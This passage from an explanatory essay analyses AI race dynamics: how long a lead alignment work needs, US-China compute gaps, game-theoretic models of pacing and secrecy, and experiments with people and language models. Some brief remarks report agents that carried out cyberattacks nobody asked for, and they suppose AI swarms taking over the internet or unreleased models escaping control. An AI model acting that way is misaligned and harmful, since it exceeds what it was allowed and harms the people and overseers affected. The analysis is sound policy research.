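In the second row, racing extends the lead from 9 months to 18, but it also adds 9 months to the remaining alignment work. The leader has 6 months to spare either way. Its own speed doesn't change this margin because its deadline is the date when the follower becomes dangerous.

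In the third row, the follower speeds up because it copies the leader's models or fears being left behind. The lead is still a month longer than at the normal pace, but the plan fails by two months. In the last row, better models to study let the leader solve alignment four months earlier. The plan works again, but with only two months to spare instead of six. Racing therefore helps only if it speeds up alignment more than it speeds up the follower.

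If export controls delay the follower by a year, they push back the deadline for solving alignment by a year, however fast the leader goes, provided it stops in time. This is a good reason to prefer export controls to acceleration.

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues that proposals such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would shorten the United States' lead too little to matter. These proposals focus on matters such as making the biggest companies disclose what they have banned their models from doing. Stopping for months to finish alignment would shorten the lead much more.

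### What alignment needs time for

Alignment researchers have to test whether a model has dangerous abilities or hidden goals, work out why it misbehaves, and find ways to oversee it. A method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before a more capable one replaces it. They add that a warning from a safety test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

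Alignment is also only one of the problems that must be solved during the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other dangers that would remain even if every system did what its owner wanted, including preventive war and the use of AI to seize power. Preventing these takes laws and international agreements. Faster AI research does little to speed those up, so a lead long enough for the technical work may still be too short to put them in place.

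Advocates of racing reply that alignment research needs frontier models. Findings from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research.

Amodei accepts much of this reply but draws a different conclusion from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn an enormous amount from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. On this view, the need for frontier models does not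 justify hurrying past the current ones, which researchers have barely begun to understand.

Amodei also thinks the danger may be close. After a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His estimate of a year or two deserves some weight because he runs a company that builds such models. But it is one person's judgement, and an AI company would find it much easier to accept than an estimate of ten years.

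In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that making the risk from misaligned AI very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping to do the safety research. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States probably needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then use the lead to go as slowly as the United States could without losing.

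In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought a "slight moderation" was far too little for a danger that could kill everyone. He also criticised Amodei's January essay for not even discussing how to build the capacity to slow down later. Amodei's September essay partly corrects this omission.

Others expect alignment to need less time. Aschenbrenner's example was a six-month delay. People who think alignment advances mainly through better models will expect even a long pause to achieve little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody yet knows how much work is enough, and that decisive evidence cannot exist until sufficiently capable systems do.

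Because of this uncertainty, a short lead is unlikely to be enough. Suppose the alignment work remaining when the danger arises is equally likely to take any length of time from 3 to 27 months. A developer with a nine-month lead then has a 25% chance of finishing in time, and one with a two-year lead has an 88% chance.

The leader also has to spend the time on alignment, as planned. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, never kept the promise.

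### How large leads are in late 2026

Chinese companies can now build large AI data centres with their own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Huawei Horinger* (updated November 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts of power. Epoch expects the site to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

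The United States is still far ahead of China in computing power. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) describes the democracies' lead as substantial and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Another analysis by Epoch AI implies a wider gap. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and gets nearly 3 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects these ratios to be 11 and 9 in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

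Part of this advantage depends on American trade policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in chips would lead you to expect. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that Chinese companies were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricted chips and cracked down on copying.

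Performance comparisons suggest that the gap between US and Chinese models is shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3%.

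Such percentages are hard to convert into months. Scores can converge because the leading models are approaching the maximum, and a test of released models misses any that developers haven't released. The estimates of six to nine months are more useful for the safe-lead argument, though they are also rough.

Leads between American companies are probably shorter than the American lead over China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States, and Amodei's remark that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" suggests that none of them is far ahead. A company that is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of China can spend only two months on alignment if it slows down alone. It can spend all eight only if the other American companies slow down too. In the ChinaTalk interview,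 Amodei thought a slowdown would be much easier to arrange within the West than between the United States and China, because one law can bind all the Western companies.

On these figures, the American lead is too short for the delay Amodei wants. If the United States slowed down by one to two years while China kept its pace, a lead of six to nine months would be 3 to 18 months too short. Amodei does not propose that the United States slow down alone. His September plan has American companies slow down together and the US government seek agreement with authoritarian states, and he says the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing.

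A lead might last longer if the follower depends on the leader. Chinese developers have used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to help close the gap cheaply. Developers find this hard to prevent, and some American companies hide their models' written reasoning partly to make distillation harder. But a developer that learns by copying may slow down when it has nothing new to copy. *America First* (2026), a Substack essay, suggests that the United States might therefore be able to slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty.

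Suppose China is six to nine months behind and would advance at half its present speed without new American models to learn from. It would take 12 to 18 months to catch up. That is about enough time for a one-year delay, but not a two-year delay. If China kept 90% of its speed, it would take only 7 to 10 months.

Nobody has a good estimate of this percentage. *America First* admits that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and notes that Chinese researchers have invented techniques that American companies now use. It also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to make progress internally. That would protect their lead, but it would not give researchers more time to solve alignment, because an unreleased model can also escape control.

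Many Chinese companies also release their models' weights, so other developers can download a model and build on it. Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese competitors. The leader's deadline depends on its fastest follower, so it is risky to rely on any one follower being slow.

### Whether the first to finish wins

Even if the leader finishes its alignment work in time, it must still prevent the follower's unaligned system from causing a disaster a few months later. Advocates of racing expect superintelligence to make this easy by giving its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of the world.

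Aschenbrenner compared this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

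Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI improves through many small steps, a country with level 30 AI might be able to dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture even once designed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slight advantage in AI models turns into military domination when energy, minerals, manufacturing and alliances also matter. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that AI would soon run robot factories, and that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces before then.

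A large lead may also be hard to get. When extra data and computing power bring diminishing gains, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can catch up by distilling the leader's model or stealing it. On a five-level security scale, where a developer at the top level can keep out the most determined state attackers, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no quick way to reach level 4 or 5. Aschenbrenner shared this worry, and warned that a less careful thief could go through the intelligence explosion faster than the developer it stole from. Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might also attack the leader's project before it is finished.

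None of this is conclusive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. AI could make companies much better at defending themselves, and states might not dare to attack. An intelligence explosion could also put the leader far ahead.

They respond to this last possibility by arguing that a country has an advantage only while it controls its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. Even if the leader stopped partway through to finish alignment, as an advocate of the safe lead might suggest, it would not necessarily have more time to do so, because an intelligence explosion widens the gap in capability but not necessarily the gap in time. If a follower is two months behind and goes through the same explosion at the same speed, it reaches the point where the leader stopped two months later, however far ahead the leader looked. The leader gains time only if the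 follower is slower. The American advantage in chips could matter most here, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show how these doubts affect the choice to race. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because racing together is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then no better than joint restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant.

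Even after this change, the numbers imply that a country with any doubt about its rival should race, because racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. But the numbers don't account for the danger that a country racing alone also loses control of its system. Lowering the value of racing alone to 2.5 to reflect this danger would reduce the trust threshold from 100% to 67%.

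Their case also depends on a country's ability to influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless, because they think no real opponent is like that. Racing to build a safe lead may convince a rival that it has to race too, and holding back makes this less likely. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. By September 2026, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described the United States and China as racing to build ever more powerful models even as both expressed concern about the risks.

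## What changes when moves are repeated and progress is hidden

In most of the games so far, each developer chooses only once. Real developers choose again with every model they train, and they can change their approach after seeing what a rival has done. Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the version of the two-farm example without salt, a farm that breaks an agreement to pump moderately earns 4 instead of 3 in the first year. If its neighbour then pumps heavily every year, the farm that broke the agreement earns only 2 a year from then on. It gains one unit once and loses one every year afterwards, so a farm that expects to be in business for a long time does better to keep the agreement.

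The threat works only if there is a next year. Suppose both farms know that the water will run out after ten years. In the tenth year neither has any punishment to fear, so both pump heavily. Since they will do that whatever happened in the ninth year, nothing deters cheating in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Players can sustain cooperation only if they don't know which round will be the last and care enough about later rounds.

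### A prize that ends the game

Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event. The game ends once a country has it, so a country that got there by cheating escapes punishment. Their repeated game includes this possibility.

In each round, two countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability p, no AGI arrives, and both collect an interim return from any progress they have made. That return is C for each if both held back, D for each if both raced, and F for a country that raced alone. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game, with the same h (the gain from racing alone) and c (the shared cost).

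Suppose both countries hold back until one of them cheats, and then both race for good. Restraint is stable if

(p/(1 − p))(C − D) + c > (1 − p)h + p(F − D).

The left side is what a country loses when a lasting joint race replaces lasting restraint. It would get D instead of C in every round before AGI arrives, which is p/(1 − p) rounds on average, and it would bear c at the end. The right side is what the cheating country gains by racing alone in the first round, which is a better chance at the prize if AGI arrives in that round and a better interim return if it does not.

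The table uses h = 2, c = 1, C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5.

| Chance that no AGI arrives in a round | Loss from a joint race | Gain from racing first | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Only just |
| 20% | 1.125 | 1.8 | No |

Since h is greater than c, these countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. When they choose repeatedly, the threat of punishment sustains restraint while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If each country had to pick one strategy for the whole game, restraint would fail at every value of p, because a country would do better by racing alone whether or not AGI arrives. As p approaches zero, the condition for restraint in this fixed-strategy game becomes c > h, the same as in the one-shot game.

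An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as the prize gets nearer. Abraham and colleagues hold p fixed and leave a changing p to later work, but the farms suggest what could happen. Suppose both countries know that p will drop permanently from 90% to 20% in the sixth round. They will race from then on regardless of what they did before, so the threat of a future race can't deter cheating in the fifth round, and a country that cheats in that round gains 0.55 and loses nothing later. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. Uncertainty about when AGI will come within reach can help the agreement last, because a country that cheats today might lose the benefits of restraint for many rounds.

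In a stag hunt, countries that trust each other can hold back to the end, because with c = 3 the loss from a joint race is greater than the gain from racing first at every value of p.

Punishment also requires that somebody notice the cheating. If p is 90%, a country gains from cheating only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven rounds before the punishment begins. If p is 60%, two rounds are enough. Countries therefore have to detect cheating faster when AGI is nearer.

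### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that watch each other continuously and can change speed at any moment. A firm can pause, race at full speed or do anything in between. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier.

A safety threshold moves forward at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. It represents the state of alignment research, or how well prepared institutions are. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the frontier passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can rise with the size of the gap. A pause doesn't remove this risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

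Until then, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. The firms care only about profit.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it races on.
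- Two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are somewhat past it, they pause. If they are too far past it, they race.

Which strategy is stable depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster at which a race starting at the threshold would have the same value as it does under the actual risk, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Stable strategies |
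|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit when both firms race instead of pace. Each firm gains from its own faster progress and loses from its rival's. If the hazard is lower than this extra growth, both firms earn more in a race, and neither wants an agreement to slow down. The upper cutoff is the growth in profit a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is higher because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit whether or not the firm slows down.

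Fudenberg and Koh's main illustration is easier to follow if we treat one unit of time as ten years. Racing then raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, both firms discount future profit at 30% a year, and safety moves at half the speed of a racing firm. The cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. At a hazard of 9%, joint pacing is worth 4.0 times current yearly profit to each firm, and joint racing is worth 3.45 times. Both firms do better if they both pace, but each should race if the other always races.

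These regions correspond to games from the one-shot analysis. Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in a deadlock, since both prefer the race. Between the cutoffs, they are in something like a stag hunt. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because a rival sees a firm start racing and responds at once, so neither can race alone long enough to profit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms starting level at the threshold can sustain pacing if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing.

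That is encouraging only if the risk is high enough for firms to want to pace, and firms that care only about profit would tolerate a lot of risk. If racing made profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing, such firms would prefer to race at any effective hazard below 20% a year, which is equivalent to about an 18% chance of disaster each year. When firms prefer racing and discount the future heavily enough, no system of threats and promises can stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses a disaster would cause everyone else.

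The most profitable arrangement for firms is not always the safe one. For some parameter values, two firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing, even though each accepts the danger from the other's turn.

### What moves the boundaries

Three changes favour pacing: a higher risk at each distance beyond the threshold, faster safety progress and more patient firms. Patience matters when the risk grows with the gap, because the worst danger comes late in a race and an impatient firm gives it little weight.

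Two firms that hurt each other more by advancing have more to gain from slowing down together. If the risk is the same everywhere beyond the threshold, raising β from 10% to 15% a year reduces the lower cutoff from 5% to 2.5%. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, more enmity never makes a race safer, because the teams cannot act on their shared interest.

Whether firms pause can also depend on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 9% a year everywhere beyond the threshold. Two tied firms will then pause if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they value the profit they would give up more than the safety they would gain, and they race even under the pacing strategy. Firms that would have kept an agreement made early may therefore refuse the same agreement once safety has fallen too far behind.

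### Why a leader may pause alone

Above the upper cutoff, a firm may slow down even though it knows its rival will not, but only if it is ahead. Because the leader sets the frontier, slowing down removes the danger until the follower catches up, whereas a follower that slows down does not change the risk.

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and has a lead equal to one year of progress at full speed. If it paces itself, advancing only as fast as safety does, a racing follower catches up in two years. With a hazard of 9% a year, those two years of safety are worth slightly less to the leader than the growth it gives up. Pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 3.40 times the leader's current yearly profit, while racing at once is worth 3.45 times. With a hazard of 12%, pacing first is worth 3.22 and racing at once 3.13, so the leader slows down for the sake of its own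 profits, without needing a promise from the follower.

Such a pause helps less if followers are also dangerous. In the model of three racing labs, each lab's research adds to the danger. Gan found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly.

### Why better safety research does not end the race

Racing might become pointless if safety research moved almost as fast as AI itself, because a firm could then stay safe while giving up very little. Whether this happens depends on how danger begins.

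If crossing the threshold immediately brings a fixed risk, faster safety progress does remove the racing equilibrium, because the advantage of racing shrinks towards zero while the risk stays the same.

If the risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium. When safety research advances nearly as fast as a racing firm, the gap opens slowly, so the danger of racing and its advantage both shrink. In the example with safety at half speed, racing remains an equilibrium as long as each year's worth of progress beyond the threshold adds no more than about 7.5 percentage points to the yearly hazard. As safety's speed approaches that of a racing firm, this limit falls towards 4 points but never below. If each year's worth of progress adds less than that, racing can always remain an equilibrium, however productive the safety researchers are.

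### The lag between building and releasing

All of this assumes that each firm sees immediately how fast the other is moving. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay by making each firm's capability visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys the model and starts earning money from it.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race until its rival notices, and the longer that takes, the larger the lead it can build. The rival may then punish it by racing too, but this cannot undo the existing lead. If working safely means going at half speed and the rival takes a year to notice, the firm can gain a permanent lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress.

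If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. If it always lies between the cutoffs, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is enough to deter cheating, however long the cheating stays secret. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the example above, with a constant hazard beyond the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
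|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.4 years |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |

With a lag of six months, the firms can pace at a hazard of 6% but not at 5.5%, though both would prefer pacing to racing in either case. Hidden progress brings back the prisoner's dilemma that visible progress had removed. In an industry where profits, discounting and danger all ran five times as fast, the limits would be one-fifth as long. The lag also makes joint racing an equilibrium at every level of risk, so a developer that expects a race may still join one.

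A firm can therefore gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator, because its rival then has less to fear from pacing.

The model treats a secret system as harmless until its release. In reality, a developer that cheated would face some danger before earning anything from the system, which should make cheating less attractive. But people could no longer tell from public capabilities how close the world was to disaster.

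### An agreement with a time limit

In RAND's game, agreement gets harder as AGI approaches. Gan (2026) found in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a pause between two countries can become harder to keep even if frontier AI stops advancing.

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep building data centres. A country that secretly starts to advance therefore has more computing power each month and needs less time to catch up with the frontier. This leaves its rival less time to discover the cheating and respond.

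In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. After two years of pause, it would need 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In month 19, the time falls below 6.9 months, and the necessary monitoring starts to cost more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

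These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so they are weak evidence of how long a real pause would last. The mechanism depends less on these assumptions. If a pause limits only what countries do with their chips, their ability to break it quickly keeps growing.

### Why the 2013 model favoured secrecy

In the 2013 race model, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability. Fudenberg and Koh, whose model differs in several assumptions, find that visible capabilities make restraint easier.

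| | Race model of 2013 | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices** | Each team chooses its safety level once | Each firm can change speed at any time |
| **What becomes visible** | How capable each rival is | How far each rival has advanced, and so whether it has sped up |
| **What a lead brings** | The leader wins the race outright | The leader earns more while the game continues |
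| **Source of danger** | How few precautions the winner took | How far the frontier is beyond the safety threshold |

The first difference matters most because firms that choose repeatedly can use what they know about a rival's progress to detect a broken agreement. In the 2013 model, a team that learned its rival was close behind could only use that knowledge to decide how much safety to give up, because the game left no time for an agreement or a punishment. Armstrong and colleagues saw this possibility. In a footnote to their suggestion that teams might keep their knowledge secret, they conceded that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

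The rule that the leader always wins also contributed, as Emery-Xu and colleagues showed by adding luck to the race.

A published test score shows how capable a developer is and whether it has sped up. Publishing scores should therefore help developers that are trying to keep an agreement and have time to respond to a breach, but it could still do harm in a final sprint, when no time is left.

### When seeing more makes firms wait

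Transparency does not always help, even when choices are repeated. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can stop developing but cannot start again. Their progress creates a risk of disaster that lasts until both have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race cannot go on forever once the danger is high enough, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. If the rival takes too long to find out, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

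When each firm also fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, even an agreement to stop at the same moment may fail. Each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. Faster news strengthens this temptation because a firm loses less by waiting.

In the paper's example, if one time unit is a year, continuing is extremely dangerous. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

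- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can sustain an agreement to stop together, though racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival will soon see it and follow.

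A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse if trust is poor, while a large one would help. The difficulty depends partly on the assumption that a stop is permanent. Stopping first would be less risky for a developer that could resume at any time if its rival did not follow.

### How far these results reach

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model two firms that know exactly how risky their technology is. Real developers disagree about the risk, and one optimistic developer can be enough to keep a race going, as in the one-shot game. Adding firms also gives more chances for one of them to cheat in secret. *Racing to Ruin* argues that its result for perfectly visible stops extends to any number of firms, but it doesn't claim this for stops that rivals see late.

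*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that only a disaster can end the game, so a firm that gets ahead by cheating can always be punished later. This isn't guaranteed in RAND's game. If a decisive system can arrive at any time, a firm that races secretly for six months might win during those months, and the lags that firms could tolerate would be shorter than in the table.

Finally, firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* don't choose how much safety work to do, and the threshold advances at the same speed whether they race or pause. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by contrast, speed takes resources away from safety work. If the same were true of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, a race would slow the threshold as well as speed up capabilities. Two firms that started racing believing they could pause later might then find safety too far behind for either to want to wait.

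## How people and AI models play race games

In the models so far, players work out their best choice. Other researchers have studied developers that copy whoever is doing well, or have had people, language models and policy experts play out a race.

### Copying the winners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a large population of teams that meet in pairs and race through many rounds of development. A safe team pays for precautions in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The two teams share a small income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Teams then tend to copy the approach of others that earn more per round.

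Suppose the prize is close and worth far more than the income teams earn along the way. Let a safe team's average return against another safe team be 1.

- Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r, so each averages s(1 − r). Teams are better off if all play safe when r is above 1 − 1/s.
- In a population split evenly between the two approaches, a safe team gets 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets 2s(1 − r) and s(1 − r). Copying therefore favours safety only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

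If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the cutoffs are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of a setback | Approach that spreads | Approach that pays more if all adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

The middle range is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and a stag hunt above that. In the stag hunt range, copying still leads to the bad equilibrium because a team would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. With five teams in each race, the upper cutoff rises from 78% to 94%, since a single unsafe team can beat all the safe ones.

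When the prize is distant, the problem can reverse, and teams can play safe even when unsafe play would earn them more. Suppose two teams share an income of 4 per round and precautions cost each safe team 1. Two safe teams earn 1 each, while two unsafe teams earn 2 each before setbacks, so unsafe play earns more as long as the risk of a setback is below 50%. But teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can displace unsafe teams at any risk above 25%, even if nobody monitors safety. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but they measure welfare by the teams' own earnings, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

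Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied who competes with whom. Unsafe play became much less common in networks where a few teams had many rivals and most had few, but barely changed where every team had the same number. The second case may be closer to frontier AI, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

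Imitation also requires many races with visible results, and nobody could learn from a race that ended in extinction. Developers can still copy a rival's working practices.

### People playing for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a similar race into an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

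They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time, knowing each other's earlier choices and progress. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned points. A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival chose safe and 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points if the rival chose safe and 2 if the rival chose unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the two were tied, they split the prize.

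A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30% risk. A company that finished behind kept its points no matter how many unsafe choices it had made.

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table gives a player's expected points if both players always play unsafe (racing) or both always play safe (restraint). The last row shows what people did after the first round.

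| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone** | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| **Joint restraint** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Joint racing** | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| **Restraint alone** | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| **Unsafe choices** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Between these two fixed strategies, the game is a deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%. People chose the unsafe option more than half the time in all three groups.

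Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and those who took more risk in a separate gambling task did not play less safely. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose the unsafe option about 8 percentage points more often than the others. This comparison is weaker because the groups differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

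A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. After a rival made an unsafe move, the odds that the player would choose unsafely in the next round were roughly twice as high. This fits the idea that people match each other's moves, which could sustain either a race or restraint. The researchers found this pattern after their predictions had failed, and they caution that it does not prove that one move caused the next.

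The evidence that falling behind makes people play less safely is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were further ahead tended to be more likely to play unsafe again.

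Under these rules, players who expected to lose also had good reason to play unsafe, because unsafe moves earned more points in every round and only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. Some of the unsafe choices at 90% may therefore have been sensible.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares the first five rounds of this game as played by humans and by seven language models. Each model played against copies of itself.

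| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's play varied far more than that of most models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe patterns. The opponents may explain part of this difference, because people played strangers with different habits and each model played only against itself.

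Players also differed in ways that the averages don't show. After the first round, Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people played almost the same at 60% risk as at 90%. A rival's last move was the best predictor of play for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind the model was.

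A sentence in the prompt could greatly change how a model played. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. The rates in the table therefore describe models under one set of instructions, and a company that used a model to plan its strategy could get very different advice by wording its request differently.

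It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The detailed test of understanding used a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, so a model can make a legal and plausible move without tracking who is winning.

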